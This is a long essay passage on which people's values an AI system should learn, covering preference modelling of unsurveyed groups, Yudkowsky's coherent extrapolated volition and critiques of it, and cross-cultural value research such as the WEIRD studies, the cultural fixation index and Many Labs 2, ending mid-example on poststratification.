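These schemes all predict missing answers. In a grid with a row for each person and a column for each question, a column is empty if nobody was asked that question, and a row is empty if that person was never surveyed. If the company's thousand respondents have answered thirty questions about family disputes, it may want to fill in a thirty-first column, perhaps about a son whose parents dislike his fiancée. It can base each of those predictions on thirty answers from the same person, but it has no answers from the woman in the farming district and must fill in her entire row.

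Virtual democracy is designed for the new column. It assumes that a person's weights stay roughly the same from one question to the next, and the company can check this by hiding some of each respondent's answers and predicting them from the rest. Lee's 90 per cent accuracy in Pittsburgh was for predictions about people who had already answered many questions.

The new row needs another step. In a model like Kim's, the estimate of a person's weights is roughly a compromise:

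estimate = w × (weights suggested by her own answers) + (1 − w) × (average weights of similar people)

The share *w* grows as a person answers more questions. The woman in the district has answered none, so *w* is zero and the company knows only the average of "similar people" in its sample. It might use American women of her age who live with a grandparent, but they could have quite different views about what a daughter owes her parents. An American may live with her grandmother because rents are high or because she is unusually devoted to her, while in the district every family lives that way. The district's families may also care about who will work the land when the daughter leaves. If none of the company's thirty questions involved a farm, the respondents' answers contain no information about how much weight that deserves. This comparison may not meet statisticians' formal conditions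 for when people in a sample can stand in for people outside it.

Researchers can easily generalise from their participants to society without noticing. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the car's choice as the one that society considers least catastrophic, with society represented by the people who visited the website. They also describe a parallel project in which Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare types of kidney patient, and used the answers to learn "societal weights" for breaking ties between patients. In both projects, the mathematics predicts how the participants would judge new cases, and it is an assumption that these predictions hold for everyone else.

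Leike counts it as an advantage that the simulated panel's members need not match anyone the developers managed to hire. He suggests that the model could even supply the perspective of a group that doesn't exist, such as Asian transgender men who were born in Sweden in the 1950s and love the novels of Greg Egan. This might work because a language model is trained on far more than the recorded debates and may have learned something about farming families from other sources. Experiments are needed to find out how accurate such predictions are. Leike expects worse results for rare views and for cases unlike the training data, and warns that the models may reproduce harmful stereotypes.

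A defender of modelling can reply that the company will make some prediction about the district whatever it does. If it releases a system trained on the Americans' average, it assumes that the district's people agree with the Americans. A model that uses what is known about the district will often do better, and if it also reports its uncertainty, the company will know where its guesses are weakest. I find this a persuasive argument against ignoring absent groups, but it doesn't make the new row as easy to check as the new column.

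The company could hide whole groups instead of single answers. For example, it could remove Pakistan from the Moral Machine data, predict its preferences from the other countries and compare the prediction with what the Pakistani players chose. This is a much better test of projection, but it is possible only for places that supplied players. The reasons a district supplied none, such as poor internet access or a language the site didn't offer, may be correlated with different values. Leike describes a similar limit. He wants developers to keep checking simulated debates against real people, and says this works well only when the simulated backgrounds belong to people who could hold the debate themselves. To check its prediction for the farming district, the company would have to recruit some of its residents.

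## The case for including everyone

Recruiting residents would make the company's prediction more accurate. Some writers think the residents should count no matter how well the company can predict their wishes, because a system that affects everyone should act on everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky applies this principle in CEV by including every living human in the extrapolation base. The woman in the farming district starts with the same weight as the company's chief executive, although a strong, settled wish can still outweigh a weak one.

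Inclusion in this sense, as with Fred, gives her wishes weight in the result without requiring anyone to question her.

### Advice to an adversary

Yudkowsky regards AI programmers as ordinary people who have done nothing to deserve a larger vote than anyone else. They will influence the outcome anyway, since even handing the decision to humanity is their choice, and he takes this as a reason for restraint.

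Not everyone will agree about what restraint or fairness requires. Yudkowsky's character Dennis thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky imagines accepting advice from anyone about how to build the AI, but deleting each adviser's name from their advice before reading it, so that Dennis can't recommend himself. Even if Dennis is completely selfish, he won't recommend listening to people who claim the world, because someone else would get it.

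Yudkowsky applies the same idea to enemies. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. One of them proposes working out what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one, then following that advice themselves. He would ignore advice to study the Qur'an and carry it out, so they need advice he could accept, and their best argument for it is that he would want them to follow it too. They tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself rather than trust his present opinions, and to include the whole world, because they can't persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky likewise asks what he would advise them, and follows that advice himself.

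The argument also applies to less alarming rivals. Suppose the farming district had its own AI project, whose engineers thought Americans neglected their grandmothers, while the company's engineers thought the district held its daughters back. Neither team would want the other to consult only its own community, but both could follow a rule of consulting everyone and recommend it to each other.

This argument will persuade only builders who fear they might be mistaken. Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by people like Dennis and projects without moral caution, and admits he doesn't know whether the remaining ones would have anything to fight over. Deleting names is also better at ruling out bad bases than at picking one, since neither "consult everyone who has ever lived" nor "consult the wisest" contains a name.

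The second of those rules is the general form of the Nobel-laureate proposal. One of Yudkowsky's readers, Samantha Atkins, suggested that a rare individual might already have the vision that most people would reach once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that somebody must first define wisdom. If the programmers define it, they choose the rulers, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy". The AI could instead work out what humanity, on reflection, would count as wisdom, but then the base includes everyone from the start. He adds that even the best people might not be good enough, in which case the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and he asks why it shouldn't then extrapolate everyone.

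That last step is hasty. Yudkowsky says an extrapolation has to build on a person's present judgment, so its starting point may matter a great deal. His point about definitions is stronger, because it applies even if some people are wiser than others.

### Giving people less to fight over

Including everyone in the base might also prevent a conflict over whose wishes the AI follows. Arbital describes Alice and Bob, who each want the AI to follow their own idealised wishes. Alice needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, but they have no reason to prefer her wishes to Bob's unless hers are closer to their own. Extrapolating the wishes of all five is the obvious settlement. Economists call this a Schelling point, or focal point, which is an option people can settle on because each expects the others to see it as the natural choice.

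Agreement is easier because nobody knows the result yet. Arbital compares Alice and Bob to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program their own figure into an AI, but both might agree to program in the rules of evidence and let the AI find the answer. People who disagree about daughters and grandmothers might likewise agree on a procedure, as long as they do so before seeing what it produces.

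This reasoning covers people who could cause trouble if the builders left them out. Arbital uses it to exclude the dead and other mammals, who can't protest or withdraw their support. Very young children and uncontacted tribes can't either, but the article includes them for four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems more callous than ignoring the dead, the powerless will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simpler boundary than "everyone alive who has heard of AI".

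For an uncontacted tribe, the argument about relatives is weak, because the relatives haven't heard of AI either. The argument about living in the future is better, but it applies equally to people not yet born, whom Arbital leaves out. So the case for including the tribe depends mostly on decency and on keeping the boundary simple. The farming district is in a similar position, because its people could object but are unlikely to stop anyone from building anything.

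A commenter on the Arbital article, probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, denies that equal weight for each living person is an especially strong focal point. The commenter gives the characters rival proposals. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants it for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would add future generations. The commenter says these are a tiny fraction of the plausible options and that none stands out enough to end the argument.

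The commenter also thinks peace and equality require different divisions of influence. To prevent a fight, a settlement must give each party enough influence that nobody gains by breaking it. Equal weighting takes influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. In a project with a thousand equal contributors, each one's share would fall by a factor of eight million, from a thousandth to an eight-billionth. Enormous growth in wealth might make up for this if people only wanted happy, normal lives, but many also care what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes conflict however rich everyone becomes.

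The reply pointed to new parts of the article, on selfish majorities and on why to include everyone, but expressed doubt that they would satisfy the critic. These additions don't really answer the point about influence. A bargain among the people who could stop the project would probably favour the powerful, and the farming district would get whatever they chose to give it. The best case for including the district is therefore that leaving it out would be unfair.

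### A say for everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle in democratic theory, leaving people out would be unfair because everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. The principle often conflicts with the usual practice of giving a say to members of an existing political community.

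*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, then nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. If a town dams a river, for example, farms downstream dry up, and if it doesn't, the farmers lose nothing. Whom a vote on the dam affects therefore depends on which option wins, which depends on who votes. The town can't wait for the result before deciding whether the farmers may vote, so it has to include everyone whom any of the options *might* affect. Since a government could put almost anything on its agenda, that means nearly everyone in the world.

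*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this expansive reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle can't set the boundaries of electorates, which was its original purpose. That is a serious defect when deciding who should vote in a town. It matters much less for a superintelligence, which could affect anyone, so we don't need to draw a boundary among the living. But CEV includes only the living, while a superintelligence would also affect people who aren't born yet, and the principle gives no reason to exclude them.

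Including everyone does not require giving everyone an equal say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people's interests give them a right to take part, those with more at stake could claim more votes. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, describes both views and finds that influence in proportion to stakes fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting votes in proportion to stakes.

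Weighting people by their stakes in a rule could help the farming district. A rule about job offers and grandmothers may matter much more to a family that farms together than to one whose grandmother has a pension and her own flat. If it mattered four times as much to each district resident as to each city resident, a district of 100,000 people would count as much as a city of 400,000. But the company would also have to predict how much the rule matters to people it hasn't asked, whereas to weight them equally it needs to know only how many there are.

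*Defining the demos* rejects the whole approach. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and some beings with interests aren't agents. Limits on what a group may do should protect outsiders instead. A person may run her own life as long as she doesn't injure others, and similar restrictions can apply to a group that governs itself.

On this view, the company could train its system on American answers as long as it didn't injure the district. That seems reasonable for an ordinary product, since people in the district can ignore its advice or use another system, but only if they know whose values it reflects. The view is harder to apply to a superintelligence that sets rules for the whole world, because nobody could opt out. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as an injury, and the company and the district might disagree about whether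 persuading a daughter to leave injures her family.

### If most people are cruel

Phlebas wanted a smaller base partly because the majority might be unkind. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who imagines a cruel future and recoils from it is using a standard that exists in a human mind. He argues that CEV should extrapolate that standard, including people's wish to be better than they are. The person who recoils does have such a standard, but that doesn't establish how many others would recoil too. Yudkowsky admits that his belief that most people want to be better comes from intuition, and that such reasoning is worthless as evidence.

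Arbital considers a harsher case, in which 90 per cent of people, even after ideal reflection, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The usual reasons for sharing control with that majority fail here. Being fair to the majority would be unfair to the slaves. Excluding it wouldn't betray any of the builders' supporters, because by assumption the majority never supported the project. A passionate minority couldn't block slavery, because the owners would want their slaves just as badly.

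Arbital's remedy gives the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want on reflection. It separately works out what the contributors would want, weighting each by their contribution, and their idealised selves accept or reject the first result. They can't edit it.
2. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result.
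3. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors may reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow, not because they hope for a better one later. The AI also removes any worry about the vote from the people it extrapolates, so that nobody's idealised wishes change to please the contributors. Arbital justifies the filter in the second step as poetic justice, because if acting without regard for others is acceptable, the ruthless can't complain when the builders do it to them.

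This keeps the contributors' influence very small. The process can end in three ways, so they can supply at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about the future. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He was willing to allow programmers about three attempts at a starting process, and gave the same figure.

The vote is still a privilege, and the people who hold it would probably come from a few rich countries. If everyone's combined wishes produced an outcome that the contributors could tolerate but the farming district found monstrous, the district would have no vote to stop it. This may matter little in ordinary disagreements between cultures, such as the question about the daughter, where neither answer is horrible enough to justify a rejection. For the same reason, the vote is much better at preventing slavery than at protecting a way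 of life.

### Wishes about other people

With equal weights, the woman in the district has about one eight-billionth of the influence on any question, including questions about herself. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that this makes CEV dangerous to the people it includes. Other people have wishes about her, some of them hostile, and she has no special influence over whether the AI adopts them.

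Cederborg's example uses a version of CEV that Arbital takes from Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if a random draw will pick one delegate to decide everything, although no draw takes place. This rule gives minorities some bargaining power. Without it, Cederborg notes, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

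Now suppose a few people are fanatics who sincerely want all heretics to suffer as much as possible. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky supposes that such people make up 1 per cent of the population, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an ordinary person values heaven at 1 and an empty future at 0, the best she can expect from the draw is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

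That is slightly worse than nothing, so her delegate would let the fanatics have the entire future in return for leaving her alone. But Cederborg's fanatics want more than resources. They will give up their small chance of inflicting the worst punishment only if the other delegates agree to a lesser one. If a superintelligence could devise a punishment a million times as bad as heaven is good, ordinary delegates would accept anything milder than about −10,000, and they would agree to even more suffering if the threat were worse.

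Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He wrote that it was more than enough reason not to negotiate from a random draw, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg observes on his forum profile that nobody had noticed the problem for over a decade.

Other ways of treating people equally can also favour unusual people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg's follow-up from January 2025, considers an AI that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance and then maximises the total. He asks what kind of person would gain disproportionate influence. A simple case suggests an answer. If someone cares only about one feature, which occurs in a share *p* of possible futures, then after rescaling, the difference between having it and not having it is

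1 / √(p(1 − p))

The difference is 2 for a feature found in half of all futures and about 100 for a feature found in one future in 10,000, so a person with one rare obsession can outweigh almost fifty people with a common concern.

Cederborg proposes giving each person influence over wishes that concern her. The AI would count a wish about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could then no longer use their threat, and since the same rule applies to everyone, nobody gets special treatment. Cederborg thinks almost everyone should oppose any AI that simply does what a group wants, because all such designs lack this protection. But his example only shows a problem with one bargaining rule. A design that made harmful actions very easy to block might avoid the disaster without giving people control over wishes about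 themselves.

The remedy also has drawbacks. A convicted murderer might not approve of the AI counting his neighbours' wish to keep him in prison. In the family dispute, the AI could still count the chemist's view that the daughter should leave home, because it expresses concern for the daughter's well-being. But if the daughter objected, the AI would ignore her parents' wish that she stay to look after her grandmother, because that wish mainly expresses concern for somebody else. The rule therefore comes close to settling the dispute in favour of letting the daughter decide, as most of the American respondents wanted, before anyone has consulted the district.

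Yudkowsky had a similar reason for not building individual rights into CEV. When a reader worried that a majority might coerce a minority, he answered that adding a bill of rights would impose the programmers' values on humanity, and that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He also thought that a collective process could later choose to give individuals full control over themselves, but that a process built on individual control could never change back. This is a good argument for caution if the collective process gets through its early decisions without doing anything terrible, but Cederborg doubts that it would.

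### Equal weight and unequal information

Even if the designers solve these problems, including someone in the base doesn't guarantee that the AI will correctly identify what they want. Yudkowsky accepts that measures chosen to suit humanity as a whole may not match the best decision of any actual person. Whether being modelled as part of a population counts as having a say is a separate ethical question.

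In a universal base with equal weights, only about 12 per cent of the weight belongs to people in WEIRD societies. Suppose the average answer to the question about the daughter is 4 in WEIRD societies and 2 elsewhere. The average for humanity is then

0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 2 = 2.24

If the company asks only people in WEIRD societies and assumes that the rest of the world agrees with them, it gets 4. It has counted the farming district at full weight but substituted other people's opinions for the district's own, so the result is the same as if it had left the district out.

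The choice of base still matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. The answer of 4 is correct if the company wanted only the values of WEIRD societies, but it is wrong by almost two points on a five-point scale if the company wanted everyone's. In that case, the company has a reason to find out the true figure. The size of the gap is made up for this example, and the real error depends on how much people's values differ between cultures.

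## How much values differ between cultures

If values hardly differed between cultures, the company could use its thousand Americans to predict almost anybody. Psychologists have often worked as if this were roughly true. *The weirdest people in the world?* cites a count of the subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, in which 68 per cent were American and 96 per cent came from Western industrialised countries. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples were entirely undergraduates on psychology courses. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

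Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan say researchers could safely generalise from a narrow group of subjects if people everywhere were much alike in the relevant respect, or if people varied but the subjects were near the middle of the human range, so that guesses based on them were never very far off. Their review of experiments from different populations found that both conditions often fail. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make the lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, the strongest illusion in any of the 16 societies tested. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

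Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan deliberately left personal values out of their review, because psychologists already expected those to vary, and looked at traits that researchers had assumed to be universal. They also list many similarities between cultures, including the facial expressions that Yudkowsky cited as evidence of psychological unity. The part of the review most relevant to the company's question is about fairness.

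### Fairness towards strangers

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have a sum of real money to divide. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or rejects it. If the second rejects it, both get nothing. Players in industrialised countries, most of them students, typically offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and often reject offers below about 30 per cent. If people cared only about money, the first player would offer as little as possible and the second would accept any offer.

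By the mid-1990s, some researchers took these results as evidence of a universal, evolved sense of fairness. Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model to explain them. The model matched the students' behaviour only when players could learn how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds. The three concluded that people evolved to protect their reputations, and still behave fairly in a game where nobody will find out.

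Henrich and other researchers then ran the ultimatum game and related experiments in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in Africa, Amazonia, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and others accepted them, much as the original model, which left out reputation, had predicted.

The second phase of the project compared people from 15 societies, including American adults who weren't students. In the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse the offer, the Americans made the highest average offers, nearly double those of the Hadza foragers of Tanzania and the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. In the ultimatum game, the Americans made the second-highest average offers, after the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea.

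The researchers measured each society's willingness to punish by calculating which offer would earn the first player the most on average, given how often people there rejected each amount. This offer is low where people accept almost anything and high where they turn down small amounts. The Americans and the Sursurunga tied for the highest offer, five times that of 70 per cent of the other societies.

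In almost half of the societies, people also became more likely to reject an offer if it was too generous. Undergraduates never did this, so a modeller with only their data would have no reason to expect it anywhere. Researchers later saw the same behaviour in Russia and China and, to a lesser degree, among non-student adults in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. Even a prediction about other Europeans could therefore fail if it was based only on data from students.

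As in the Moral Machine data, facts about whole societies predicted some of the variation. Offers were higher in societies that bought and sold more in markets and in those where more people followed a world religion, and larger communities punished more. These patterns suggest a narrower reading of the game, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan think may measure rules that societies developed for dealing with money and strangers. The company can learn little from a Tsimane player's low offer about how generous he is to his relatives or what he thinks a daughter owes her grandmother.

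### The cultural fixation index

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, used survey answers to measure cultural distance. They adapted the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ in their gene variants, by replacing the variants with answers to survey questions.

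Take one question and two populations of equal size. Let *H*ₜ be the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers, and *H*₉ the average chance when both people come from the same population. The index is

(*H*ₜ − *H*₉) / *H*ₜ

It is 0 if the two populations answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one population gives one answer and everyone in the other gives the opposite.

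Suppose the company reduces the family dispute to a yes-or-no question, whether the system should urge the daughter to decide for herself. Two thirds of Americans say yes, but one third of people in the farming district do. In the combined population, opinion splits evenly, so two random people disagree half the time. Within either group, they disagree with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 4/9. The index is (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2) = 1/9, or about 0.11.

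Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over many questions from the World Values Survey, which asks national samples about their beliefs, values and habits. They used the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 rounds. Because some societies give extreme answers more readily than others, they merged responses such as "very important" and "rather important" before comparing countries. The index therefore registers opposite opinions but misses some differences of degree, and the true distances may be larger. It also takes for granted that a question means the same thing in each country. Some of the results are:

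| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Canada is the closest country to the United States in values, and Egypt is the farthest. Japan, which psychologists often choose as a contrast to the United States, is about as far from it as Norway is.

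A modeller can't tell from a distance alone which way to correct an estimate. Sweden and Colombia are both moderately close to the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but they are 0.261 from each other, farther apart than the United States and Egypt. If the company knows only that the farming district's country is 0.15 from the United States, it knows that its American average may be wrong, but not whether the district's answer to a given question is higher or lower.

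Most of the countries in the survey are closer to the United States than to China, so a team that had to project from one of the two would usually do better with American answers. The idea that Americans are outliers therefore needs qualifying, since WEIRD subjects may be extreme in how they see lines or share money with strangers but less extreme in some of what the World Values Survey covers.

National figures can hide large differences within a country. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the average distance between regions was only 0.01 in the United States, but 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. Indian regions differ from each other about as much as the United States differs from Japan. An American company could easily underestimate these differences, because a sample from one American region is a good guide to the others. If the farming district is in India,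 a survey of a distant Indian city might not represent it much better than the American survey did.

### Small shares and opposite majorities

Two groups can have opposite majorities even when the index is small, as most of these are. On the question about the daughter, an index of 0.11 means that only about 11 per cent of the variation in answers lies between the two groups, and the rest lies within them. But if the system follows the American majority on that question, it goes against two thirds of the district.

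The reason is that the index depends on the square of the gap. If a share *p*₁ of one population and *p*₂ of the other say yes, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the index for a yes-or-no question is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / (4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))

When opinion in the combined population is evenly split, a gap of 10 percentage points between groups gives an index of 0.01, and a gap of 50 points gives only 0.25. The index can therefore be low even when groups disagree enough to reverse the result of a vote.

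A small share does imply that nationality predicts individuals badly. On the question about the daughter, many Americans side with the parents, and many people in the district would tell her to go. Someone guessing one person's answer will be right two thirds of the time if they know which population the person belongs to, and half the time if they don't.

The same reasoning works for many countries at once. Suppose a share *s* of the total variation in some value lies between countries, and the company uses the exact average of one randomly chosen country to predict the average of another. Its expected squared error is 2*s* times the total variance. If the company instead asks *n* random residents of the second country, the expected squared error is about (1 − *s*)/*n* times the total variance. The two methods do equally well when

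*n* = (1 − *s*) / 2*s*

If 2 per cent of the variation lies between countries, *n* is about 25, and if 10 per cent does, *n* is between four and five. So even when 90 per cent of the variation is within countries, the company would learn slightly more about a country's average from five random residents than from perfect knowledge of another country.

The calculation assumes a typical starting country. Projecting from a country exactly at the world average would halve the squared error, but projecting from a country two standard deviations away would multiply it by two and a half. The error therefore depends on whether WEIRD countries are outliers on the value in question, as well as on how much countries differ overall.

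A small between-country share of variation supports weaker conclusions than researchers sometimes draw from it. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked people for concrete examples of abstract values. In most cases, the examples varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually match an example from another country to the value it was meant to illustrate. Hanel and colleagues take this as further evidence against equating a culture with a nation whose members share a system of meanings. That seems right, and the matching result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain one society's values to another. But people who understand each other's examples of loyalty can still disagree about whether loyalty should keep a daughter at home.

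### Values that vary a lot and values that vary little

An average over a whole survey also hides differences between topics. On some, projection from one country would work quite well.

Krys, Yeung and Haas, with a large international team, found that people tend to place their family's happiness above their own as an ideal. The preference appeared in 98 per cent of the countries studied, and differences between countries accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance. A team that had surveyed only Americans would probably have predicted the direction of this preference correctly in almost every country.

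The size of the preference was harder to predict. On average it was weak, at 0.2 standard deviations, and it ranged from just below zero in one country to almost half a standard deviation in another. The preference doesn't settle the family dispute either, because the daughter and her parents might all put the family's happiness first and still disagree about whether the family would be happier with her salary from the city or her help at home.

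Ideals about happiness vary more systematically. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* draws on two surveys, of 7,167 people in 41 countries and 12,819 people in 49. Participants filled in a life satisfaction questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once as they thought the ideal or perfect person would. The level of satisfaction they considered ideal varied with how WEIRD their country was. In some places people think the best life contains less than the greatest possible happiness, so it is much safer for a designer to assume that people prefer happiness to misery than that everyone wants to be as happy as possible.

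Values seem to differ most between cultures on tolerance, sexuality, religion and obedience. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tracked 40 values from 1981 to 2022, using World Values Survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. National values moved apart overall, despite television, trade and the internet. They diverged most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, a Scimex summary for journalists, mentions growing differences over whether prostitution can be justified and whether children should learn religious beliefs. Australia and Pakistan, for example, have moved apart on divorce and on whether children should be obedient.

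Obedience is close to what the company wants to know about, so this makes its American average a less reliable predictor. It also means that old data can mislead. A modeller who measured the gap between the two countries in the 1980s and assumed it would stay the same would now be wrong about at least one of them.

In the same study, neighbouring countries have become more alike even as the world as a whole has diverged, and countries with similar incomes per person have held similar values throughout the period. To predict the values of a country that nobody has surveyed, the company would therefore do better to start from that country's neighbours, or from countries about as rich, than from the United States. These patterns come from people's present answers and don't show whether the differences would remain after people reflected on their values.

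### Educated people abroad

The company might respond by recruiting people in other countries. The easiest to reach are university students and paid online survey takers, who are often highly educated. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, tested how well such people represent their societies. They took World Values Survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries and used the cultural fixation index to compare people of high and low education, income and social status within each country.

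More educated people were significantly closer in their values to WEIRD countries. They weren't significantly closer to China, Russia or India, so education doesn't just make people more like the citizens of any large, influential country. According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), in 70 per cent of the countries the highly educated were significantly closer to the United States than the less educated in the same country. Russians with little education, for example, were very distant from Americans, but those with a degree were much closer.

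White stresses that educated people around the world still differ a great deal, though their values as a whole have shifted in a Western direction. But even a moderate shift could mislead the company in two ways. Suppose the average answer to the question about the daughter is 4 in the United States, 2 in the farming district's country, and 3 among that country's university students. If the company uses the students to represent their country, its estimate will be one point too high. If it uses them to test how well the American average predicts their country's, it will find an error of one point when the real error is two, and may conclude that projection works better than it does.

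Balancing the foreign sample by income probably wouldn't remove this bias, since income and self-reported status didn't show the same pattern. The company would need to recruit people with little schooling, who are harder to reach online. More than 700 million adults have never been to school.

Muthukrishna attributes the finding to the Western origins of modern school systems, which pass on values along with skills. This is plausible, but the survey can't rule out other explanations. Families with more Western values may be more willing to send a daughter to university, and graduates often move to cities, where they meet different people. The students are unrepresentative whichever explanation is right, so the cause hardly matters for sampling.

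### The dispute over Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) seems to be evidence against large differences between cultures. It repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and about half of the original findings held up. The results depended much more on the experiment than on the location, and exploratory comparisons between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures showed very little difference.

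Other researchers have used these results to argue against culture as an explanation for failed replications. *Kinds of Replication* describes the effects as mostly either reproducible or not, and says the lab or sample made little difference. In *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, Gervais (2021) accepted that the project was a good test of whether results differ between volunteer sites, at least for the experiments it included, but objected to its broader claims about WEIRDness.

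Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, developed the objection in detail. Their team included Gervais, Muthukrishna and the three researchers who wrote the original WEIRD article, so they had a stake in the outcome. They argued that the participants were too alike for the comparison to reveal much. Americans made up 39 per cent of them, and the sites recruited through universities and an online work platform, which tend to attract educated people. Although the project covered 36 countries, participants' countries were on average 0.062 from the United States on the cultural fixation index, closer than Germany, which is 0.069 away on the same updated data.

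Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also criticised how Klein and colleagues had classified countries. Klein and colleagues scored each country on the five parts of the acronym WEIRD, combined the scores, and split the countries into two groups at the mean. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the other. They also assigned participants the culture of the country where they took part, although about 16 per cent had been born elsewhere. At one site in the United Arab Emirates, most participants were migrants.

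Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated such a study to find out what it could detect. They set the effect at a typical size in the United States, 0.35 standard deviations, and made it weaker in more culturally distant countries. The project's test for WEIRDness detected this pattern only 28 per cent of the time even when the effect vanished in the most distant countries, and 4 per cent of the time when the effect halved there. The real project had found significant differences in 3 of its 28 experiments, or 11 per cent, which falls between those two figures.

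This is a good reason not to treat the null result as evidence that culture doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that culture matters. The simulated effect was also larger than most of the real ones, whose median was 0.15, and an effect that is close to zero everywhere can't vary much between countries. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the real data using the cultural fixation index instead of the two categories, most effect sizes for culture rose slightly, but this didn't substantially change the project's conclusions. They attribute this to the lack of variety among the participants, which reanalysis can't fix.

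The company needs to know how much average answers differ between groups, which even a perfect version of Many Labs 2 would not have measured. An experiment measures how much people's responses change when the researcher changes something. Suppose half the respondents in each country read that the grandmother has recently fallen ill, and this lowers their average answer from 4 to 3.5 among the Americans and from 2 to 1.5 in the farming district. A replication project would report the same half-point effect in both places, but the American average would still be two points too high for the district.

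## What it takes to correct a sample drawn from one culture

The farming district probably has a smaller share of graduates and a larger share of rural residents than the United States, and a census would show both shares. If such differences explain why its people would answer differently, the company can adjust its American average for them. In the basic method, called poststratification, survey statisticians sort the sample into subgroups and reweight these to match their shares of the target population.

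Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, imagine a sample of 400 men and 600 women from a population with equal numbers of each. If 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women are obese, the raw rate is 18 per cent, which is too low because the sample has too many women. Giving the two rates equal weight yields 20 per cent. In general,

target mean = Σ (subgroup's share of the target population) × (subgroup's mean in the sample)

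Suppose the company asks people in culture A, yes or no, whether the system should urge the daughter to decide for herself. It wants to know how many people in culture B would say yes, and it sorts people by where they live.

| | Share of A | Say yes in A | Share of B | Say yes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 80% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Rural | 20% | 40% | 70% | 20% |

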